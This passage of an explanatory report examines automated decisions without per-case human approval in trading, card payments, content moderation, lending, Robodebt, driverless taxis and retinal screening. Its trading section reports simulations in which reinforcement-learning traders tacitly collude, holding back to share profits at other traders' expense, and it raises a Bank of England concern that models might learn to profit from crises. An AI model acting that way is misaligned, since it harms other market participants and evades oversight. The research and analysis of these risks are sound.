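A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest. Sixty-five were "hard" blocks, which traders cannot override, and the rest were "soft" blocks, which they can. The one soft block meant to check the size of the whole basket showed only that the value was unavailable, because of the missing price feed. The trader overrode the soft warnings. A final pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders as about 196 billion dollars, some 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

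The earlier evidence on approval fatigue makes this less surprising, but many alert people would also have missed the serious warnings, because the system mixed them in with hundreds of others and let users dismiss them all with one button.

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | 444 billion dollars |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | 248 billion dollars |
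| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | 7 billion dollars |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | 163 billion dollars |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 billion dollars |

The execution algorithm also limited the losses because it was set to spread the sale over the day. In 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the basket but 24 times what the trader had intended. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

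The live monitoring failed. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other desks and checking the news to find out why it was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later.

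The trader found the mistake after a screen of total exposure showed, at 9:07, that the desk would lose money if share prices rose, when it should have gained. The position was 800 million dollars and growing quickly. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10. The same person had clicked past 711 warnings but noticed the problem once a single figure showed what the orders were doing to the firm's position, so a useful approval screen might lead with that figure.

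In London, Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control would have stopped the entire order. The hard block on each share in the basket was $2 billion, too high to stop many of the orders. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and had never reviewed it.

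Within two weeks, the firm added a basket limit of 4 billion dollars, cut the limit per share to 250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. It also added a block on orders that were too large compared with a share's normal daily trading. The two regulators fined it a total of about 62 million pounds. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them, and considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. Citigroup's own risk and compliance staff had also repeatedly found weaknesses in those controls, and earlier trading incidents had exposed more.

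Even the new basket limit is 69 times the size of the trade the desk intended. It would stop another $444 billion mistake but not a $3 billion one, which is more than the firm actually sold that morning. A much lower limit would block legitimate large trades, and staff would soon ask for exceptions. Fixed limits generally have this weakness, and the tighter limits on individual shares only partly make up for it.

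### Why each firm's limit can miss a shared problem

Knight and Citigroup each needed a better internal limit. The 2010 crash would have been harder to prevent that way because it involved many firms, most of which were following their own rules.

Suppose 100 firms each have a $50 million exposure limit, and their programs all predict a fall in the same shares. Together they can sell $5 billion worth, more than the fund set out to sell in 2010, without any firm breaking its limit. No single broker would see anything unusual unless all the firms used the same one.

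Firms' limits can make a fall in prices worse. A market maker that has reached its limit stops buying, which leaves fewer buyers for sellers to trade with. In 2010 many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply, according to the joint investigation. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed buyers when sellers most needed them.

Price bands and market-wide halts address this because they respond to prices, whoever is trading. They can also cause problems. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to tell what a fund was worth when trading in it kept stopping. Traders may also rush to sell if they expect a halt. And a halt can't correct a price that drifts slowly away from what a share is worth, since it responds only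 to sudden moves.

### Will learned models act alike?

Trading programs that learn from data could make the shared problem worse. If many firms train similar models on the same data, or rent them from the same few suppliers, the models may make the same mistake at the same time. Rules that each firm's own staff write can also be wrong, but they probably differ between firms.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike when markets are under stress. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that it makes more money during a crisis, and so trade in ways that make one more likely, without anyone at the firm intending it. The committee presented these as risks to prepare for and did not report that either had happened.

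There is little observed evidence on AI trading. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically did so less than once a year. Some of the AI funds also traded more heavily during the market turmoil of March 2020. This could be a sign of herding, but these funds are a small part of the market, and many human investors were also selling that month.

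Regulators would have trouble detecting the problem if it developed. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI and lacked consistent data. To judge whether firms' models are too similar, a regulator would need to know which suppliers and data the firms share, or test how the models respond to the same simulated crisis.

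The risk also depends on how much firms let AI do. Few British financial firms expect to let AI agents execute trades soon, but market makers already use simpler learned models that could also behave alike.

### Collusion without an agreement

Learned models might also cooperate at other traders' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several AI traders had private information about an asset's value. Each used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn the most. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

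If a trader with good information buys heavily, the price rises quickly to the asset's true value and the profit disappears. If all the informed traders buy a little at a time, they can share a larger profit, but each is tempted to buy more than the others. In the simulations, the trading programs learned to hold back and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. As a result, prices reflected the programs' information less well, and other traders bore the cost.

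Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen. In the first, the price clearly reveals what others are doing, and the programs can learn a form of punishment. If one trades heavily, the price moves, and the others respond by trading heavily too. This wipes out the gain, so holding back becomes more profitable.

The second way involves no punishment and works even when prices are too noisy for programs to infer what others are doing. Suppose that heavy trading earns a program 10 dollars on average and cautious trading earns 8, but an unlucky run lowers the program's estimate for heavy trading to 2. The program switches to caution and rarely tries heavy trading again, so the low estimate is never corrected. An estimate that is too high does get corrected, because the program keeps trading heavily and its profits return to normal. Over time, the programs all drift towards caution. Dou and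 colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the first way "artificial intelligence".

These results come from a simplified market with a few programs that learn over very many rounds. Real markets have more competitors, and a firm whose staff noticed the others holding back could profit by trading more. Still, the second mechanism is worrying because even unsophisticated models can produce it if they share the same flaw.

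The closest real evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both adopted the algorithms but not when only one did. This is what one would expect if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. However, the researchers inferred which stations used the software from how they changed their prices, and two petrol stations are very different from a stock exchange with hundreds of traders.

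Size limits, credit limits and kill switches would not catch this kind of collusion, because the programs profit by trading less. Competition law may not cover it either, since cartel cases usually depend on proof of an agreement. An investigator would have to compare prices and profits across firms over a long period, or run the firms' programs against each other in a test market and see whether they learn to limit their trading.

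## Which payments, credit decisions and online posts are decided by machine alone?

In the fastest markets, a person can't respond in time. Card payments, social media posts and small loans usually allow a little more time, but companies handle so many that paying someone to approve each one would often cost more than it saved. Software therefore decides most routine cases alone, and a person may review a case only after somebody complains.

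### A card payment from the terminal to the bank

Suppose a shopper taps her card to buy a $40 kettle. The shop's terminal sends the details to the shop's bank, which passes them to a card network such as Visa. A model at Visa estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, and Visa sends the estimate to the bank that issued her card. That bank's software checks that the card is valid and that she has enough money or credit, applies the bank's fraud rules, and sends back an approval or a refusal. All this usually takes a second or two.

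To score a payment, the model evaluates more than 500 attributes of the payment in about a millisecond, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*. PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* describes these attributes as clues that the model compares with patterns common in fraud. For instance, an unusual amount might matter more if somebody has just used the same card in another country.

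Visa supplies the score, but the card issuer decides what to do with it. If scores run from 1 to 99, a bank might refuse everything above 85 and approve the rest. It could also approve a payment that scores 80 and message the customer to ask whether she made it. Staff choose these thresholds in advance, much as a broker sets its trading limits.

Even if shoppers would wait half a minute for a person to check each payment, the number of payments would still be an obstacle. Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported 72 billion transactions in three months, or about 9,000 a second. To spend 30 seconds on each, Visa's banks would need roughly 275,000 reviewers on duty day and night.

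They would also lose money on the arrangement. Visa (2025) counted 329 billion Visa-branded transactions in its last full financial year, worth about 17 trillion dollars, or an average of 52 dollars each. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a reviewer who catches every fraud saves about 5 cents per payment, but at 30 dollars an hour, the half-minute she spends on each payment costs 25 cents.

### Why most refused payments can be legitimate

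Because fraud is rare, even a good model refuses many honest customers. At the same fraud rate, a million payments would include 1,000 frauds and 999,000 legitimate purchases. The invented results below show how the bank's threshold changes who gets refused.

| Bank refuses scores above | Frauds stopped | Legitimate payments refused | Legitimate share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 800 | 4,995 | 86% |
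| 85 | 600 | 999 | 62% |
| 95 | 300 | 100 | 25% |

With the threshold at 60, the bank wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate payments. Because there are 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, about six in seven refusals are mistakes.

Lowering the threshold from 85 to 60 stops 200 more frauds and refuses about 4,000 more honest customers. If each fraud costs the bank 200 dollars, the change saves it 40,000 dollars, which is worthwhile only if each wrong refusal costs it less than about 10 dollars. That may well be true, since PaymentsJournal cites a study in which 51% of people whose bank wrongly refused a payment used another card. The bank's calculation leaves out the harm to customers, such as a traveller who has only one card and can't pay for her hotel.

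A better model or better rules for using it can reduce both kinds of error. Visa describes a bank that cut its false-positive ratio, a measure of how many legitimate payments it flags, by 90% in eight months. Visa published the case to promote its own software, so other banks shouldn't expect the same improvement.

### How many posts does software remove alone?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content and to send the explanation to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion of these explanations from the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day. The platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

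That percentage is a poor guide to social media because the database also covers online shops, and prohibited products are among the violations platforms report most often. Platforms also define "fully automated" differently.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the separate transparency reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their reports described extensive automated removal. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions in the database as partially automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X labelled almost all of its decisions as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because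 X made them on the day the content appeared.

The transparency reports are generally more complete than the database. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 81% of them by automation, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The share depended heavily on which rule the post had broken:

| Rule | Items removed | Removed by automation | Complaints that led to restoration |
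|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

Spam makes up nearly half of the total, and without it the automated share drops to 66%. Software can recognise the same advertisement posted 10,000 times, but judging whether an insult is bullying may require knowing if the two people are friends.

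Some automated removals also rely on an earlier decision. Facebook's matching software looks for copies of images, videos and text that Meta has already found to break its rules. If a moderator made the original decision, the removal repeats a human judgement, but nobody has checked whether the new post uses the material differently, for example in a news report.

TikTok relies on automation even more. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

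Those moderators could perhaps approve every removal if they did nothing else. Each would have to judge about 28,000 uploads in six months, or roughly 220 per working day, at about two minutes each. But harmful videos would stay up until they were reviewed, and the moderators would have no time to answer complaints or look for violations the software had missed.

Checking every post that stays up would be far harder than checking those that are removed. Users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram in three months of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). No human reviewer will ever check most of the rest. Meta also plans to use large language models to reduce human review further and focus its reviewers on the most sensitive and difficult cases.

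### Why appeals don't measure the error rate

Users who challenge a platform's decision often win. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms reversed 39% of the decisions in 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025.

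People choose which decisions to appeal, so this doesn't mean that a third of all removals are mistakes. If Facebook removes a photographer's exhibition poster as pornography, the photographer has more reason to complain than a spammer who can open another account. Facebook received about 2.25 million complaints about removals in the first half of 2025, fewer than one for every ten items it removed.

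Dividing the 786,034 restored items by all 23.8 million removals gives a much lower error rate of 3.3%. That is probably too low, since many people with a good case never complain. Restored items are also an inexact count of mistakes, because some complaints concern removals from before the period. Meta notes too that a restoration doesn't always mean the removal was an error, and that some errors are never reversed.

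Checking a random sample of decisions gives a result that doesn't depend on who complains. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted on and has people label whether each item breaks its rules. Sometimes two people check an item, and a third settles disagreements. On this measure, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

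If 9% of Facebook's EU removals in the first half of 2025 were wrong, that would be about 2.1 million mistakes, and Facebook corrected at most 786,034 of them after complaints. The estimate is rough because the 9% is a worldwide figure from a later period and Meta's own reviewers judged which removals were wrong. But it suggests that most people whose posts Facebook wrongly removes don't get them back by complaining.

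Combining different kinds of decision can also hide errors. Meta later reversed 4.1% of the automated actions it took on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. For Facebook users' ordinary posts alone, the rate was higher in every EU language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure probably includes closed accounts. Software closed about 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU in that period, most of which were presumably fake and had no honest owner to complain.

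These figures don't include harmful posts that a platform fails to remove. Recall, the share of violating content that a system catches, is meant to account for those. Trujillo and colleagues list a recall of 52% for Facebook's automated moderation. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, so the platforms probably aren't measuring the same thing.

### Loans without an underwriter

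Software now does most of the underwriting for small personal loans, which means deciding whether an applicant is a good enough risk. Upstart (2026), an American company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, told investors that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention by the company.

In a typical application, the borrower enters her income and agrees to a credit check. Software confirms her identity, compares her stated income with bank or payroll records, and estimates the chance that she won't repay. The lender might approve applicants below 5% at an interest rate that reflects the risk, refuse those above 15%, and send the rest to an underwriter.

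Staff also get the cases in which the software can't confirm the facts. A self-employed plumber may have no payroll record, so an employee has to read his tax return to check whether his information is true. The model may still decide whether he is a good risk.

Upstart's 90% is a share of loans, so it leaves out applicants who didn't get one. Suppose a lender's software approves 90 loans automatically and sends another 40 applications to staff. If ten of those 40 applicants get loans, 90% of loans are fully automated, but staff handled 31% of the applications. The figure also doesn't show how many people the software refused.

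Lenders automate credit decisions mainly to save money, since most borrowers could wait a day. An underwriter who earns 40 dollars an hour and spends half an hour on an application costs 20 dollars, which is 2% of a 1,000-dollar loan but less than 0.01% of a 300,000-dollar mortgage. Mortgage lenders in the United States therefore use software alongside people. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, offers a program that either approves a loan as eligible or returns "refer with caution". An underwriter may still be able to approve a referred loan by hand. Even when the program approves a loan, the lender is responsible for verifying the borrower's information.

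A lender finds out that it approved a bad borrower when the borrower stops paying, but it gets no such evidence when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so its model can't be corrected for that mistake. Meta can re-examine a deleted post, but an underwriter can't tell from an old application whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though it would have to accept the extra losses.

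The applicant may not recognise the mistake either. American lenders must give their main reasons for a refusal, which helps if the credit file contains a debt that isn't hers. In Europe she may have a right to human review under Article 22, as in the SCHUFA case. She can also apply elsewhere, but that won't help much if every lender buys the same faulty score.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with much simpler technology. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to claim money back from people it said had been overpaid welfare. Its central calculation was simple division, and the scheme used no learned model.

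Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year or for a period of employment. Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income.

Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. A woman works for half the year, earning 2,000 dollars a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives 500 dollars for each of the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only 50 dollars a fortnight. The calculation therefore gives a false overpayment of 450 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights, and the government demands 5,850 dollars that she doesn't owe.

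Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. But people often claim benefits because they have lost a job or work irregular hours, so the rule was least accurate for many of the people it was used on.

Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch between tax and welfare records could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department instead wrote to welfare recipients, who had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the department could fall back on the average. The earlier checks had protected people by finding out what they had actually earned. Requiring an official to approve each debt would not have fixed the scheme, because an official who had only the average to look at would have approved the same false debts.

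The July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law required evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight, so an average was not enough to prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

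Some people won their appeals. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare cases ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The department didn't appeal these rulings, so these cases didn't reach a court, and the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. Other people kept receiving the letters. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato brought in the Federal Court.

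When the court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from roughly 433,000 people, an average of around 4,000 dollars each. The government had collected about 751 million dollars of that.

### Who has to correct a mistake?

| Mistake | Cost to the person | How quickly it can be reversed | Who has to act first |
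|---|---|---|---|
| Refused card payment | Usually a short delay | Minutes, by confirming the payment or using another card | Cardholder |
| Removed post or closed account | Lost audience, contacts or income | Hours if the platform agrees, months if it doesn't | User |
| Refused loan | A worse loan elsewhere, or none | Days or weeks, if the applicant can find the error | Applicant |
| False Robodebt claim | About 4,000 Australian dollars on average, and sometimes severe distress | Up to several years | The supposed debtor |

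The person affected has to act first in all four cases. When the machine makes the opposite mistake, the company or government loses the money and has its own reason to investigate. A bank will look into a run of frauds its system missed without waiting for a customer to ask, but it may never hear about a customer who paid in cash after her card was wrongly declined.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove content automatically. It guarantees human involvement only when a user complains, because platforms can't decide complaints solely by automated means.

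As with rejected job candidates, reviewing only the contested cases saves much work. Facebook had to consider 2.25 million complaints about removals instead of approving 23.8 million removals. Facebook and Instagram also decided complaints quickly, in a median of 0.9 hours. Correcting mistakes only after a complaint is probably reasonable for a wrongly removed holiday photograph, but it works less well for an election post that is useless the next day.

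Users who still disagree can go to an outside body, though this takes much longer. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, TikTok and other platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says it took 65 days on average to issue a decision, and its decisions don't bind the platforms. Of more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, 72% went to the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content in dispute. Including these defaults, users won 88% of the decisions, but nobody had examined whether the platform was right in those cases. Where the centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

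People who had lost their accounts fared worst. They sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but it could review fewer than 150 because the platforms did not supply enough material for the rest. A user could follow the whole procedure without a person reviewing the reason for the ban.

An appeal system also favours people with time, confidence and good records. A Robodebt recipient who had kept her payslips had a much better chance of a successful appeal than one who had moved house twice or was too ill to open the letter. If an agency reviews only the cases that people contest, it will tend to correct the mistakes that affect people best able to look after themselves.

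Organisations can take on some of this burden by checking a random sample of decisions that nobody has appealed. They can also treat a successful appeal as evidence about similar cases. If Meta sees an unusual pattern of appeals against removals by its matching software, it rechecks the original item on its list. Correcting that entry can stop the software from wrongly removing further copies. The Australian government could have done the same in 2017 by suspending the averaging rule after the tribunal rejected it and rechecking every debt that depended on it.

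## Where do machines act alone when lives are at stake?

Driverless taxis and some missile defences act without anyone approving each decision, mainly because a person would answer too late. They do this even though a car crash or a missile launch can't be undone, whereas a deleted post can be restored on appeal. A device that screens for eye disease also works without a doctor's approval. Its patients could safely wait for a specialist, but many never go to one.

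### What remote staff do for driverless taxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. The car's software steers, brakes and chooses lanes. If it can't interpret something, such as an odd road closure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and replies. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The software resolves most of these situations without advice, and it doesn't have to follow the advice it receives.

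Waymo's remote assistants don't watch the cars between questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If assistants had to approve each manoeuvre, Waymo would need roughly one per moving car and would save little by removing the driver.

Approval would also be too slow. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American support centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. If an assistant abroad had to approve an emergency stop, the request and reply would take half a second, and pressing the button another quarter. At 30 miles an hour, the car would travel about 10 metres before it began to brake, even if the assistant was already watching and didn't pause to think.

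In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked to a stop, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. A remote assistant, who had no part in the decision to brake, then phoned the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

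On the scale described earlier, Waymo's assistants are consultants, who answer questions but don't control the work. The cars decide on ordinary manoeuvres fully autonomously. Other companies give remote staff more power. May Mobility's staff can approve a driving choice that would take the vehicle outside its normal limits, according to a letter released with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and WeRide in China employ people who can drive the cars remotely.

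In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman disputes Waymo's description of its remote assistants, arguing that they are drivers "in a very real sense" even though they don't steer. An incident in Austin on 12 January supports him. A Waymo car had stopped near a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No". The NTSB found that the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, but the software had correctly stopped the car, and the assistant's mistake set it moving again.

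It is hard to tell how often such answers matter. US Senator Edward Markey asked the companies how often their vehicles request help, but neither May Mobility nor Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, gave a figure.

### Do driverless taxis crash less often?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The approximate counts below come from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

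| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers divided the number of crashes in local police records by the miles people drove in the same areas. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

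People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers also raised the human rate for injuries, to 3.77 crashes per million miles. If 68 of every 100 injury crashes are reported, the human rate without this correction would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars with few safety features, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. The cars also keep to roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare separately. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected in 271 million miles.

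The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

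The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and a stricter or looser standard would change the numbers. But the study used a different method from Waymo's and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement makes it very likely that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate.

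The same can't be said of driverless cars in general. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates per mile.

### School buses and closed freeways

A low crash rate can hide a situation that self-driving software repeatedly gets wrong. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses with flashing red lights. The recall was a software update, which Waymo had already installed the month before. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one incident, a car stopped briefly and then continued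 while a student was crossing.

Something similar happened on freeways. Some Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles in June 2026. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that its cars entered closed freeway lanes in another eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November.

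California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from incidents involving closed lanes, but at the end of November it still had no permanent fix. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return.

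A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions, lost sight of the officer and then collided with something. Waymo had finished updating the software two weeks before the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo's crash statistics are of little use in judging the freeway problem because the human benchmark excludes freeways. The incidents also show that thousands of Waymo cars share the same software faults, whereas a driver who ignores road signs endangers only the people near one car. Waymo can update all its cars at once, but an update may not fix the fault, which is the reason for the school-bus inquiry.

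The freeway ban works like a limit in automated trading. Regulators keep driverless cars off a whole kind of road until they have better evidence, rather than judging individual lane changes. New state rules add a faster restriction for emergencies, letting officials order driverless cars out of an area and keep others from entering, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

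### An eye test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but doctors can usually prevent this if they find the damage early, often before the patient notices anything. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye exams, but many miss them, partly because the exams require a separate trip to a specialist.

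LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, lets an ordinary clinic test for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. A member of staff photographs the back of each eye, and software analyses the pictures. In April 2018 it became the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The device is allowed to decide only whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eyes and decides on treatment. If not, the clinic repeats the test in 12 months. The software gives no result if the photographs are too poor. The FDA authorised it for adults with diabetes who haven't been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it doesn't test for other eye diseases such as glaucoma.

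Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They recruited 900 people at ten primary-care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience with the camera and received four hours of training. Each patient also had more detailed photographs and a scan of the retina taken, and experts at a separate reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the device's result.

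Full results were available for 819 patients:

| Experts' finding | Device referred the patient | Device cleared the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The device caught 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. After they adjusted for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, both above the targets they had agreed with the FDA. The company paid for the trial, but it fixed those targets in advance and didn't grade the patients itself.

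About 27% of the referrals were false alarms, which sent patients to a specialist unnecessarily. The 25 missed cases are more serious because a doctor checks only positive results, so these patients would have gone another year believing their eyes were fine.

An imperfect test can find more disease than a better one that many people skip. In a 2024 randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had their examination. If the doctors caught every case among those who came, they would find about 22% of the disease, while a device with 87% sensitivity would find about 87%. The gain for adults would probably be smaller, because more of them go to their appointments.

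Digital Diagnostics, which makes the device, says it accepts liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance. This is unusual. The doctor who orders the test doesn't have to vouch for a result she couldn't check, so she is less likely to be blamed if it is wrong. She is still responsible for using the device on the right patients and following up on the result. The American Medical Association's policy also places liability for misdiagnosis by autonomous systems on their developers.

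Use grew slowly after the device was authorised. In a study published in 2024, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large database of American insurance claims and found about 15,000 for autonomous retinal screening by mid-2023, including tests on competing devices. The database doesn't cover everyone, and clinics may test patients without filing this kind of claim. But about 38 million Americans have diabetes, so in its first five years the technology clearly reached only a tiny fraction of the people it could help.

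### Defences that fire on their own

Militaries have let machines fire without approval for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic mode.

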